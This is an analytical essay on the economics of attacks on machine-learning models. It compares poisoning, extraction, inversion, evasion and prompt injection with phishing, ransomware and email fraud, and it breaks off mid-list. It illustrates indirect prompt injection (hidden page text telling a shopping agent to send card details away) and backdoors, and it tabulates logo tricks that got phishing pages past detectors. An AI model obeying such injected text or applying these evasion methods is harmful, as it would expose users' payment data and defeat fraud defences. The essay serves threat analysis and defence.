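# Why criminals seldom attack AI models, and what would change that

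## Attacks on models and the economics of crime for profit

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build one that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and run a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its answers match the labels. The finished model can sort new photographs. Banks use such models to flag suspicious payments, and email providers use them to catch spam. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text in much the same way.

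Anyone who can alter a model's training examples, or watch how it responds to carefully chosen inputs, can misuse it in ways that ordinary software does not allow. Researchers call the study of such misuse adversarial machine learning. The field is about two decades old and has produced thousands of papers, many of which describe working attacks. Criminals who want money have mostly ignored these attacks and instead send fraudulent emails, steal passwords and lock companies' files for ransom.

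A model-level attack works through what a model learns or computes. A thief who downloads a company's model with a stolen administrator password may profit greatly, but this is not a model-level attack because it doesn't exploit the model's learning. The model-level attacks whose rarity needs explaining are poisoning, inversion and extraction. Evasion is different because phishers have used crude forms of it for decades.

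### How the attacks differ

Evasion means getting a model already in use to misjudge an input by changing the input, not the model. For example, a phisher might blur the bank's logo on a fake login page so that an image-reading detector no longer connects the page with the bank.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, and the damage becomes part of the model. For example, if an email provider retrains its spam filter on user reports, a spammer could open thousands of accounts and use them to mark their own messages as legitimate. The next version of the filter may let those messages through. Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Others install a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer when the input contains a chosen pattern but leaves its performance otherwise intact.

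In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a model to reconstruct private data it was trained on. Someone who repeatedly queries a face-recognition model, or examines its weights, may be able to rebuild a likeness of a person whose photographs were in the training set. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that is damaging enough if the set was a list of one clinic's patients. Generative models sometimes repeat whole passages they memorised in training, such as an email signature with a phone number, and researchers call deliberately retrieving these passages training-data extraction.

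In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy or work out part of its design. For example, a firm might put a hundred thousand sentences through a rival's paid translation service and train its own translator on the results. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is routine when the other model's owner agrees to it. Definitions of model extraction vary. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), for example, also counts recovering training data as a kind of model extraction.

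Indirect prompt injection is the newest of the five. The attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads the text obeys them. For example, a shop's product page might contain a line, invisible to people, that tells a shopping assistant to send the customer's card details to another address. The method matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to browse, run code or make payments. It resembles poisoning in that the attacker plants text and waits. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by timing, since injected instructions take effect while the system is in use and classical poisoning takes effect in training. The difference matters a lot to a criminal, because a poisoner may wait months for somebody to train a model on the planted data, while an injected instruction can work on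 the next agent that opens the page.

### When a profitable attack is still a bad choice

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, offer what they call a toy model of the economics of an attack:

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The attacker in this economic model is a capable criminal group, like those that already run ransomware or large phishing campaigns. The group is short of money and working hours, which the model treats as interchangeable, an acknowledged simplification. The formula leaves out people who attack from curiosity or conviction, as well as governments, which may pay for an attack that never earns anything.

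On this account, an attacker can do better by earning more per victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation. Ransomware does well on all three counts. Almost everybody wants their files back, almost every computer holds some, and a market in ready-made tools has brought down the cost of extortion. The formula also explains why criminals leave obscure software alone. Carlini and colleagues point out that a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They focus on criminals who use LLMs as tools, for instance to search stolen email for blackmail material, which they tried on the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, but the same calculation applies when the model is the target.

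For that purpose the formula needs four more terms. An attack may fail. Turning its result into spendable money, the step called cash-out, costs something, and Carlini and colleagues fold that cost into the profit per exploit, where it is easy to overlook. The police may catch the attacker. And the hours that went into the attack could have gone into another crime, whose earnings are the opportunity cost. Written out:

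expected profit = number affected × takings from each × share kept after cash-out × chance of success − cost of preparation − expected cost of punishment

A rational criminal chooses the attack only if this figure is higher than it is for the best alternative.

In a hypothetical example, a small crew has three months and a budget of $60,000, which includes the value of its time. It could poison the training data of a payment company's fraud filter so that the filter approves a certain kind of fraudulent purchase, or it could buy a phishing kit and collect card numbers.

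| | Poisoning the fraud filter | Phishing with a bought kit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases, or victims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Takings from each | $400 | $150 |
| Share kept after cash-out | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Expected takings | $100,000 | $135,000 |
| Cost of preparation | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost of punishment | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected profit | $30,000 | $60,000 |

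The poisoning makes money, but the crew would be foolish to choose it because phishing makes more. Each fraudulent purchase brings in $100 on average, after accounting for cash-out and the chance of failure, so the attack covers its costs at 700 purchases. It becomes as profitable as phishing only at 1,300. Between those two figures, a researcher could truthfully report a profitable attack that no sensible criminal would carry out. If the number of purchases stays at 1,000, the chance of success would have to rise from 50% to 65% for the poisoning to match phishing.

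The chance of success deserves more attention than Carlini and colleagues give it. They observe that if 10% of attempted exploits fail, the potential value falls by only 10%. This is a fair description of takings when attempts are cheap and numerous, but profit falls faster because preparation costs the same whether or not an attempt succeeds. In the example, losing a tenth of the expected takings removes a third of the profit. An attack like poisoning is also closer to one large bet than to a thousand small ones. If the payment company throws out the planted data, the crew has nothing to sell after three months of work.

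The cost of preparing an attack is also easy to underestimate, because academic papers tend to count only computation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers it cheap to optimise an input that fools a malware detector compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common mark by which defenders could recognise them. Apruzzese and colleagues add that nobody will launch an attack that a defender can stop with a simple rule after its first success. They also warn against treating the contest as zero-sum, since a poisoned model might cost its owner millions in repairs and lost business and earn the poisoner nothing. Security research usually measures the damage, which is a poor guide to whether anyone would carry out such attacks for a living.

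### What the incident records contain

The best-known search for such attacks in public records comes from the same paper. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run archive that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. A keyword search can miss attacks that journalists describe in other terms, but at most eight matches in more than 1,600 reports is very few. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote a 2020 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The search does not refute the forecast by itself, because the archive covers AI failures rather than cyberattacks in general. Still, if nearly a third of all cyberattacks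 had taken this form, the archive should have contained many more reports of them.

By March 2026 the archive had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of that growth is unrelated to crime against models, because the archive covers every kind of harm in which an AI system is implicated. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* looked only at AI security incidents, combining earlier reports with newly gathered ones, and found just 32. Many of these resulted from neglecting ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

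MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of ways to attack AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 57 in a later, undated count by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. The increase is consistent with *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), which reports more than 20 new case studies from a project that ended with the April 2026 updates and focused particularly on agents and LLMs.

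The figure of 57 is not a reliable count of crimes. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that ran the project, described an earlier batch of case studies as coming from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker with the owner's consent. ATLAS has since begun to label each technique by the strength of its evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. The "realized" label does not show whether anybody made money.

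One case in the catalogue plainly did involve money. MITRE (2023) cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system. The proceeds could cover almost any cost of preparation because the model directly protected very large payments, but few models protect anything of comparable value.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) set out to check an expert ranking of LLM risks, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, against real events. They labelled 6,639 records, of which 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities. A record in these databases shows that somebody found a flaw, but not that anyone used it to steal. More than a third of all the records described no weakness in a language model.

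Lambros and Wilson found that experts ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks, but it ranked twelfth based on the records, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. They suggest that companies actively defend against it, so fewer attempts succeed. Poor returns for criminals would produce the same pattern, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. They could not estimate a rate for data and model poisoning because nearly all the relevant records came from one kind of source, so they ranked it by the experts' vote alone.

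In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, still wrote of "relatively few documented operational incidents" alongside an extensive academic literature. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and the compromise of software suppliers, and have not yet used sophisticated attacks on models at scale. The studies they cite for that preference date from 2022 and 2024, so the paper doesn't provide new confirmation of it. But they also make a newer observation, that incidents involving agents are increasing and that a significant part of them concern security.

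### What practitioners have met, and what outsiders can reach

Public archives miss incidents that companies don't disclose, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Why do so?*, anonymously surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. The questionnaire, which *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) prints in full, asked whether they had ever experienced "a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems". The wording is broad, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes.

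Only five of their descriptions were of attacks on a model, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Nine were empty or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches that may or may not have involved a model, and four concerned ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

None of the five is clearly a crime for profit. One respondent had seen job applicants flood a recruitment system to learn what it rewarded. Two reported that autonomous vehicles had misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. In one of the poisoning cases, the only detail given was that systems had been retrained to produce false outputs. In the other, employees who labeled training data at a partner firm stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. This was clearly poisoning, and the employees had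 a financial motive of a kind, but the attack gave them nothing they could turn into money.

When Grosse and colleagues asked why an attack seemed irrelevant, the most common answer for poisoning was that outsiders could not access the data. Several respondents doubted that an attacker existed. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) later tested the point about access by asking 271 practitioners what a third party could access in their own AI projects.

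| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Sending the model queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| The model's weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |

(The remaining respondents gave another answer or none.)

These figures suggest that poisoning is hard, especially on the scale that research papers tend to assume. In one review, 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. But an attacker can tamper with public data sources without any access to the company that uses them. Among respondents whose own data was closed, about 17% drew more than half of it from public sources. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models that somebody else had trained, and might inherit a backdoor from them.

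In most of the 40 papers on model copying that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Many allowed no queries or fewer than 100, and 15.6% allowed unlimited queries. Limited access can't explain the lack of attacks on services with no query limit, so the explanation has to be financial.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents turn up. Their figures support this better for poisoning than for extraction. The figures are also old, since the survey ran from April to July 2023. Respondents were mostly at European and North American companies, and the researchers excluded anyone who only used a product such as ChatGPT. The survey therefore offers little evidence about the agents that companies now build on another firm's model.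 Such agents take in text from strangers when they read email or browse the web.

### Attacks that nobody sees

One serious objection to all of this evidence is that attacks may go unnoticed, or victims may notice them and keep quiet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes "systemic underreporting" of harms from AI and treats the totals in the large databases as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that few databases cover AI security and that most take their cases from the press rather than from the affected organisations. A bank that discovered its fraud filter had been poisoned would have little reason to tell the press.

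Even victims who are willing to report attacks often have trouble recognizing them, as did the respondents who could not tell an attack on a vehicle from a malfunction. Apruzzese and colleagues had the same difficulty with phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. They thought simple tricks were the more likely explanation, but conceded that only the attacker could say for certain how a given page was made. Legal duties to report may eventually improve the record. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date this duty takes effect, although amendments have postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

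The objection rules out any exact rate. Nobody knows how many poisonings there were last year, and the number can't be worked out from a handful of keyword hits from 2022. The objection also exposes a circular argument that is easy to make here, in which the absence of reports proves that an attack is unprofitable, and its unprofitability explains the absence of reports.

The possibility that attacks go unnoticed does less to weaken the argument from costs. Researchers can estimate the cost of preparing an attack, the difficulty of cashing out and the earnings from ordinary fraud without knowing how often anyone attacks a model. The argument from access is similarly less affected, because the practitioners in the 2023 survey were describing how their systems were set up, and a training set can be closed to outsiders whether or not the company would notice an intruder. Grosse and colleagues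 allow that the practitioners may have been wrong about their own systems, and the real exposure may be greater than they knew.

The objection is also stronger for some attacks than for others. When criminals steal from customers or companies, the victim may never learn that a manipulated model let the thief through, but the missing money prompts complaints, refunds and investigations, so a method that worked at scale would be hard to hide for long. Copying a model takes nothing away from its owner, and the queries can pass for ordinary use. A person whose medical record an attacker has inferred from a model's answers has no account to check for signs of the attack. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that extraction and inversion are rare, and the argument that criminals have little use for them has to depend on who would buy the results and at what price.

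## Conventional cybercrime as the alternative

A criminal who attacks a model gives up what they could have earned from ordinary crime in that time. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Those losses are more than criminals earned, and they exclude victims who didn't complain. Fake investments, mostly in cryptocurrency, accounted for $8.6 billion of the total. But a group with the skills to attack a model would more likely see its alternative as business email compromise, ransomware or the trade in stolen passwords than investment fraud.

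### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as somebody the victim expects to pay. The criminal may break into a real mailbox with a phished or purchased password, or register an address that looks like a real one. When a large payment is due, the criminal sends new bank details. The victim makes the transfer, and the criminal tries to move the money elsewhere before anyone notices.

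In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from the title company handling a property purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of another scam and had instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. People who relay stolen money, knowingly or not, are called money mules. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank was able to recall the money because of the earlier freeze.

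The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. CyberScoop reported that most of this money left by wire transfer. The FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted in 3,900 cases that year, including other kinds of fraud, and froze $679 million, 58% of the amount at stake in those cases. Even if all the frozen money had come from business email compromise, it would have equalled only 22% of the losses from that crime. Banks also recall some transfers without the FBI's help, and mules and launderers take a share, but the criminals probably keep a good part of what they steal.

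These returns are high for a crime that requires little more than an email account, a money mule and patience. One average-sized email fraud would cover the hypothetical crew's $60,000 budget even if half the money was lost during cash-out.

### Ransomware

A ransomware crew breaks into an organisation's network, copies valuable files and often encrypts the originals. It then demands money to restore the files, to keep the copies private, or both.

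No single member has to know how to do all of this. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access. Developers lease out the malicious software, an arrangement called ransomware as a service, and certain hosting companies rent servers to anyone who pays. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to data from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ cited in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026). Control over a large company's whole network still costs much more.

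Many criminal groups get in by deceiving people. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), phishing and other deception were the most common entry methods in the second quarter of 2026, while exploitation of software flaws declined. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, describes a gang called Silent Ransom that phones law firms while posing as IT support. In some recent cases, its members walked into the offices and persuaded staff to let them use the computers.

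The ransom is easier to collect than a fraudulent bank transfer. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments in FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), an analysis of reports that financial institutions file with the US Treasury. No bank can reverse a bitcoin payment, so the crew doesn't need a mule to receive it. The crew still has to exchange the bitcoin for ordinary money without revealing who owns it, but it can hire specialists to do that. Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

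Estimates of what ransomware earns vary with what each organisation is able to see.

| Source | Period | Total | Median payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | 2024 | $734 million | $155,257 | Reports from financial institutions |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | $820 million | $59,556 | Payments traced on blockchains |
| FBI | 2025 | $32 million | Not given | Complaints from victims |
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | Not given | $150,000 | Its own cases |

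The FBI calls its figure artificially low because some victims report an attack without stating a loss. Chainalysis expects its total to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments. The medians probably differ because victims who pay small ransoms seldom hire a response firm, but their payments still appear on a blockchain. A few very large payments, several of them from law firms, raised Coveware's average to $1.88 million.

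Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, so at the median payment each victim is worth about $16,700 to a crew. This is 38 times the average price of access. A crew therefore recovers what it spends on access if one purchase in 38 leads to an extortion attempt. This rough calculation leaves out wages, software and laundering, which cost far more than access. It also uses the median payment, which is lower than the average because a few ransoms are very large.

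Making money from ransomware is getting harder, though. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while payments fell by 8%. The 28% payment rate may be somewhat low, because gangs sometimes repost old victims or claim those of other gangs. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 48%, but only among organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted. Coveware's clients paid in just 15% of cases where attackers stole data without encrypting it. Companies have better backups than they used to, and some have learned that paying doesn't guarantee anything. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete.

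### Stolen passwords

Criminals collect passwords in bulk through phishing pages and infostealers, which are programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Turning those passwords into money is harder. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a bank password therefore needs a mule to accept the reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method, such as Western Union. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. The number of mules limits the business far more than the number of passwords does, and Herley thinks this explains why stolen logins reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar.

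Most other accounts are worth even less. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank accounts. Herley thinks anyone trying to make money from the attack would have been disappointed.

Criminals have found ways around part of this problem. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. A single case can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks, so some crews evidently have plenty of money mules. Criminals can also sell company network passwords to ransomware crews, who avoid reversible bank transfers by collecting ransoms in bitcoin. Coveware reports that stolen logins continued to become more common as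 a way into victims' networks in the second quarter of 2026.

The passwords were nearly worthless until somebody found a better way to make money from them, even though they had been no harder to steal before then. The same could happen with something stolen from a model, but until it does, a successful theft may be worth very little.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most people are careless about security, but most don't suffer a break-in each year. They would if attackers always found the weakest point in any defence, as security engineers traditionally assume. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain that an attack on a mass of people has to be profitable on average, across everyone the attacker tries. Some people use their dog's name as a password, and an attacker who learns the name can occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names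 of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Herley later put the argument in mathematical terms. The average gain per attempt, counting failures, must exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Some attacks meet this condition because they scale, which means that reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much:

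C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Here C is the cost and N is the number of people attacked. Phishing emails scale this way. An attack that requires research or labour for each target does not, so the attacker has to choose targets well.

Profitable targets are hard to pick out when they are rare. Let d be the share of potential targets that would yield a profit, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker needs a visible sign that is roughly T/d times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common among the profitable ones. For comparison, Herley cites mammography figures in which a positive result is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

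Finding a suitable target is a serious obstacle to poisoning a company's model. The attacker needs a company that trains on data outsiders can influence and also relies on the model to protect something valuable. Grosse and colleagues found that few companies leave their training data open to outsiders. A stranger has no easy way to tell which ones do. Poisoning a public data set could affect many models at once, but the attacker would still need to know which of them they could make money from.

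Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams modelled a "work-averse" attacker, who keeps using an old exploit for as long as it brings in enough because developing a new one takes a lot of work up front. Their model predicts that criminals who attack on a large scale will tend to exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to use, and be slow to adopt new ones. They found support for all these predictions in data on about two million attack signatures.

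Most known vulnerabilities in ordinary software go unused. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers had exploited only about 5% of the vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. Some exploitation surely went undetected, and AI tools that find and exploit flaws may have changed the share in either direction since then. Even so, a published attack on an AI model is not unusual just because no criminal has used it.

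The recent decline in ransom payments suggests how work-averse criminals respond when an old method brings in less money. According to Chainalysis, they attacked more organisations, especially smaller ones that might pay quickly. Some began contacting victims' employees and customers, and others searched the stolen files for details that would make their threats more specific. These changes build on skills, tools and contacts the criminals already had, whereas a crew that moves into attacking models has to develop most of these from scratch. Neither Chainalysis nor Coveware noticed criminals turning to poisoning or inversion in any numbers.

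### How AI lowers the cost of ordinary crime

Language models are good at the tedious work of going through stolen files. Carlini and colleagues measured how much the models help, using an archive of half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. They assumed that the criminal had already broken in and wanted to know what the stolen emails were worth.

They first ran a conventional tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their own files. It found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords really were passwords. Language models found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100, and more than 95% of what they flagged was correct.

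| | Conventional tool | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of flagged items that were correct | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost for the whole archive | $1.50 | About $60 to $100 |

The additional passwords are worth finding only if they sell for more than the additional cost. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even price at $0.40 per password, or $4.48 per credit card number. The rounded figures in the table imply a slightly lower price, between 20 and 33 cents per additional password. Their calculation treats the labour of weeding out false hits as free, which favours the conventional tool because it produces many more false hits.

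According to Herley, many stolen passwords would sell for less than 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to modern mailboxes, because people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day. But the price of running the models is falling quickly. In their test, GPT-4o mini found passwords better than the original GPT-4 did, at a hundredth of the cost. Another hundredfold drop would cut the cost of the search to a dollar or less, making it cheaper than the conventional tool.

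The language models also worked in languages where the conventional tool was nearly useless. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, while the language models' results varied by about 6% between languages. A crew that buys stolen mailboxes can therefore use mailboxes it would previously have thrown away.

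The researchers also ran a more ambitious search for secrets suitable for blackmail. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of each employee in turn and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. Running this search on the full archive would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, which is expensive for finding one affair.

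AI can also make it cheaper to find flaws in ordinary software. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet inspect 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It reported 54 possible vulnerabilities, of which 19 were real and three were serious. This works out to $90 per serious flaw, excluding the cost of having people check the reports. The researchers judged this too expensive for criminals at the time, given how few people used each extension. Cheaper models would change that, and criminals would not need to attack anyone else's machine-learning model.

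Criminals already use AI against ordinary victims. In 2025, the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. About 70% of this money went to investment scammers, who use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations with prospective victims and fake celebrity videos to win their trust. Business email compromise that reportedly used AI accounted for $30 million, only 1% of all losses from that crime. The true share is probably higher because victims can seldom tell whether a language model wrote an email. But some scams that used AI might have succeeded without it, so the $893 million does not measure how much AI added to losses.

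The falling price of network access is another, more direct sign because it measures what criminals pay. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to $439 partly to AI-assisted tools, along with automation and a large supply of logins from infostealers, but its data do not separate these causes. Ransomware crews now pay less than a third of what they paid for access in 2023.

Cheaper AI does not necessarily make attacks on models more attractive than conventional crime, because it can lower the cost of both. In the earlier hypothetical example, preparation cost $60,000 for either crime, and the expected profit was $30,000 from poisoning a fraud filter and $60,000 from phishing. If AI halves both costs, poisoning earns $60,000 and phishing $90,000, so the crew still chooses phishing. If only the cost of poisoning halves, the two are equally profitable. If phishing becomes a quarter cheaper, the cost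 of poisoning has to fall by three quarters to match its profit.

The comparison depends on dollars saved, so the same percentage cut in costs helps the more expensive attack more. AI could therefore help a lot with an attack that takes months of expert work. But a crew that can prepare a phishing campaign in half the time can use the time it saves to run another, and there are plenty of people to target. To poison a second model, the crew would first have to find another company with something worth stealing and training data that an outsider can reach.

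## Getting scams past AI filters

Criminals do use one model-level attack, evasion, because it protects income they already have. A phisher who gets a page past a filter can sell the stolen card numbers to the same buyers as before and launder the money the same way. The hypothetical crew in the earlier example expected to take $135,000 from 2,000 phishing victims. If a new filter kept half of those victims from seeing the page, the crew would lose $67,500, so it would come out ahead by paying any smaller amount for a trick that got the page back in front of all of them.

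In online advertising, a lot of criminal income depends on getting past a filter. The Reuters reports collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* cite an internal Meta document from late 2024. According to the document, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with clear signs of fraud. Scammers are unlikely to have kept paying that much unless the advertisements brought in more.

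Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans only those at 95% or higher. It charges likely scammers below that level more for advertisements. A scammer can therefore receive a very high estimate and keep advertising. Some may alter their advertisements to get below 95%, but others are below it without trying. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

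### Altered pages at a phishing detector

In the best-known study of evasion by real criminals, published in 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company whether its phishing detector ever received adversarial examples. The detector combined several image-reading models for tasks such as recognising logos, comparing the look of pages and finding login forms. It scored each page on how likely it was to be phishing, and human analysts checked the pages with uncertain scores.

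In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and found 9,174 pages the detector was uncertain about. They went through screenshots of about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. The others had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

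| What the phisher had done | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or tiled several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording | 6 |
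| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tricks. Most of the tricks make the text in an image hard for software to read. Phishers have used such methods for decades and need little more than an image editor to apply them.

Academic attacks usually rely on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's score. An attacker who has them can alter an image in ways that people barely notice. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had made the 100 pages this way, but they couldn't rule it out, because a blurred logo looks the same whether its maker used gradients or guessed.

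The study could also have missed the most successful attacks, because analysts saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about. A criminal's page that the detector confidently judged to be legitimate would never have entered the pool.

A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by starting from known phishing pages. The researchers collected 451,514 of them between July 2021 and July 2023 and tested detectors from published research. Six detectors missed an average of 34% of the pages that imitated brands they had learned, even after the researchers updated the detectors' logo lists. Phishpedia, which identifies brands by their logos, caught 88%, but it also flagged 16% of legitimate pages as phishing. A company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to let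 more scams through.

Ji and colleagues then examined 1,000 missed pages for each of the six detectors. Again they found mostly simple differences, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. The most common visible difference in the pages Phishpedia missed was an outdated logo, which appeared in 194 of the 1,000. A phisher using an old kit would produce such a page without trying to evade detection.

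In another 206 cases, Phishpedia found a logo that looked right to the researchers but scored it as too unlike the original. Ji and colleagues suggest that some criminals may be carefully altering logos to keep them below the detector's threshold. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence of it, because every missed page in this group had to score below the threshold, whatever the reason.

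They also tested the alterations by changing the logos on the pages of 110 well-known brands and pairing the pages with misspelled web addresses of the kind phishers use. The table shows the share of these pages that Phishpedia and a stricter detector, PhishIntention, still caught.

| Logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68% | 24% |
| Calculated changes to pixels | 59% | 21% |
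| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Recoloured | 18% | 12% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

Removing the logo worked far better against both detectors than the calculated changes the researchers tried. The cropping and blurring that phishers use are therefore not a poor substitute for the academic methods.

But a phishing page also has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people and asked which were legitimate. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the real ones, while the other half saw altered phishing pages, some made in the laboratory and some from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

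People spotted the criminals' altered pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing did, while the fourth, which added typing errors, was easier to notice. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than real victims. The ordinary phishing pages also came from a different collection, and the criminals behind the altered ones may simply have designed them carelessly.

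If people really are less likely to fall for a phishing page with an altered logo, evading the detector helps the phisher less. Suppose a blurred logo doubles the number of people who reach the page. The phisher gains only if the share who fall for it stays above half of what it was. Removing the logo may be the best way past the detector and still leave the phisher with fewer victims.

### Four layers at Facebook

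The security company's detector gave a single score for each page. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with the help of a co-author at Meta, is much harder to probe. A spam post has to get through four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
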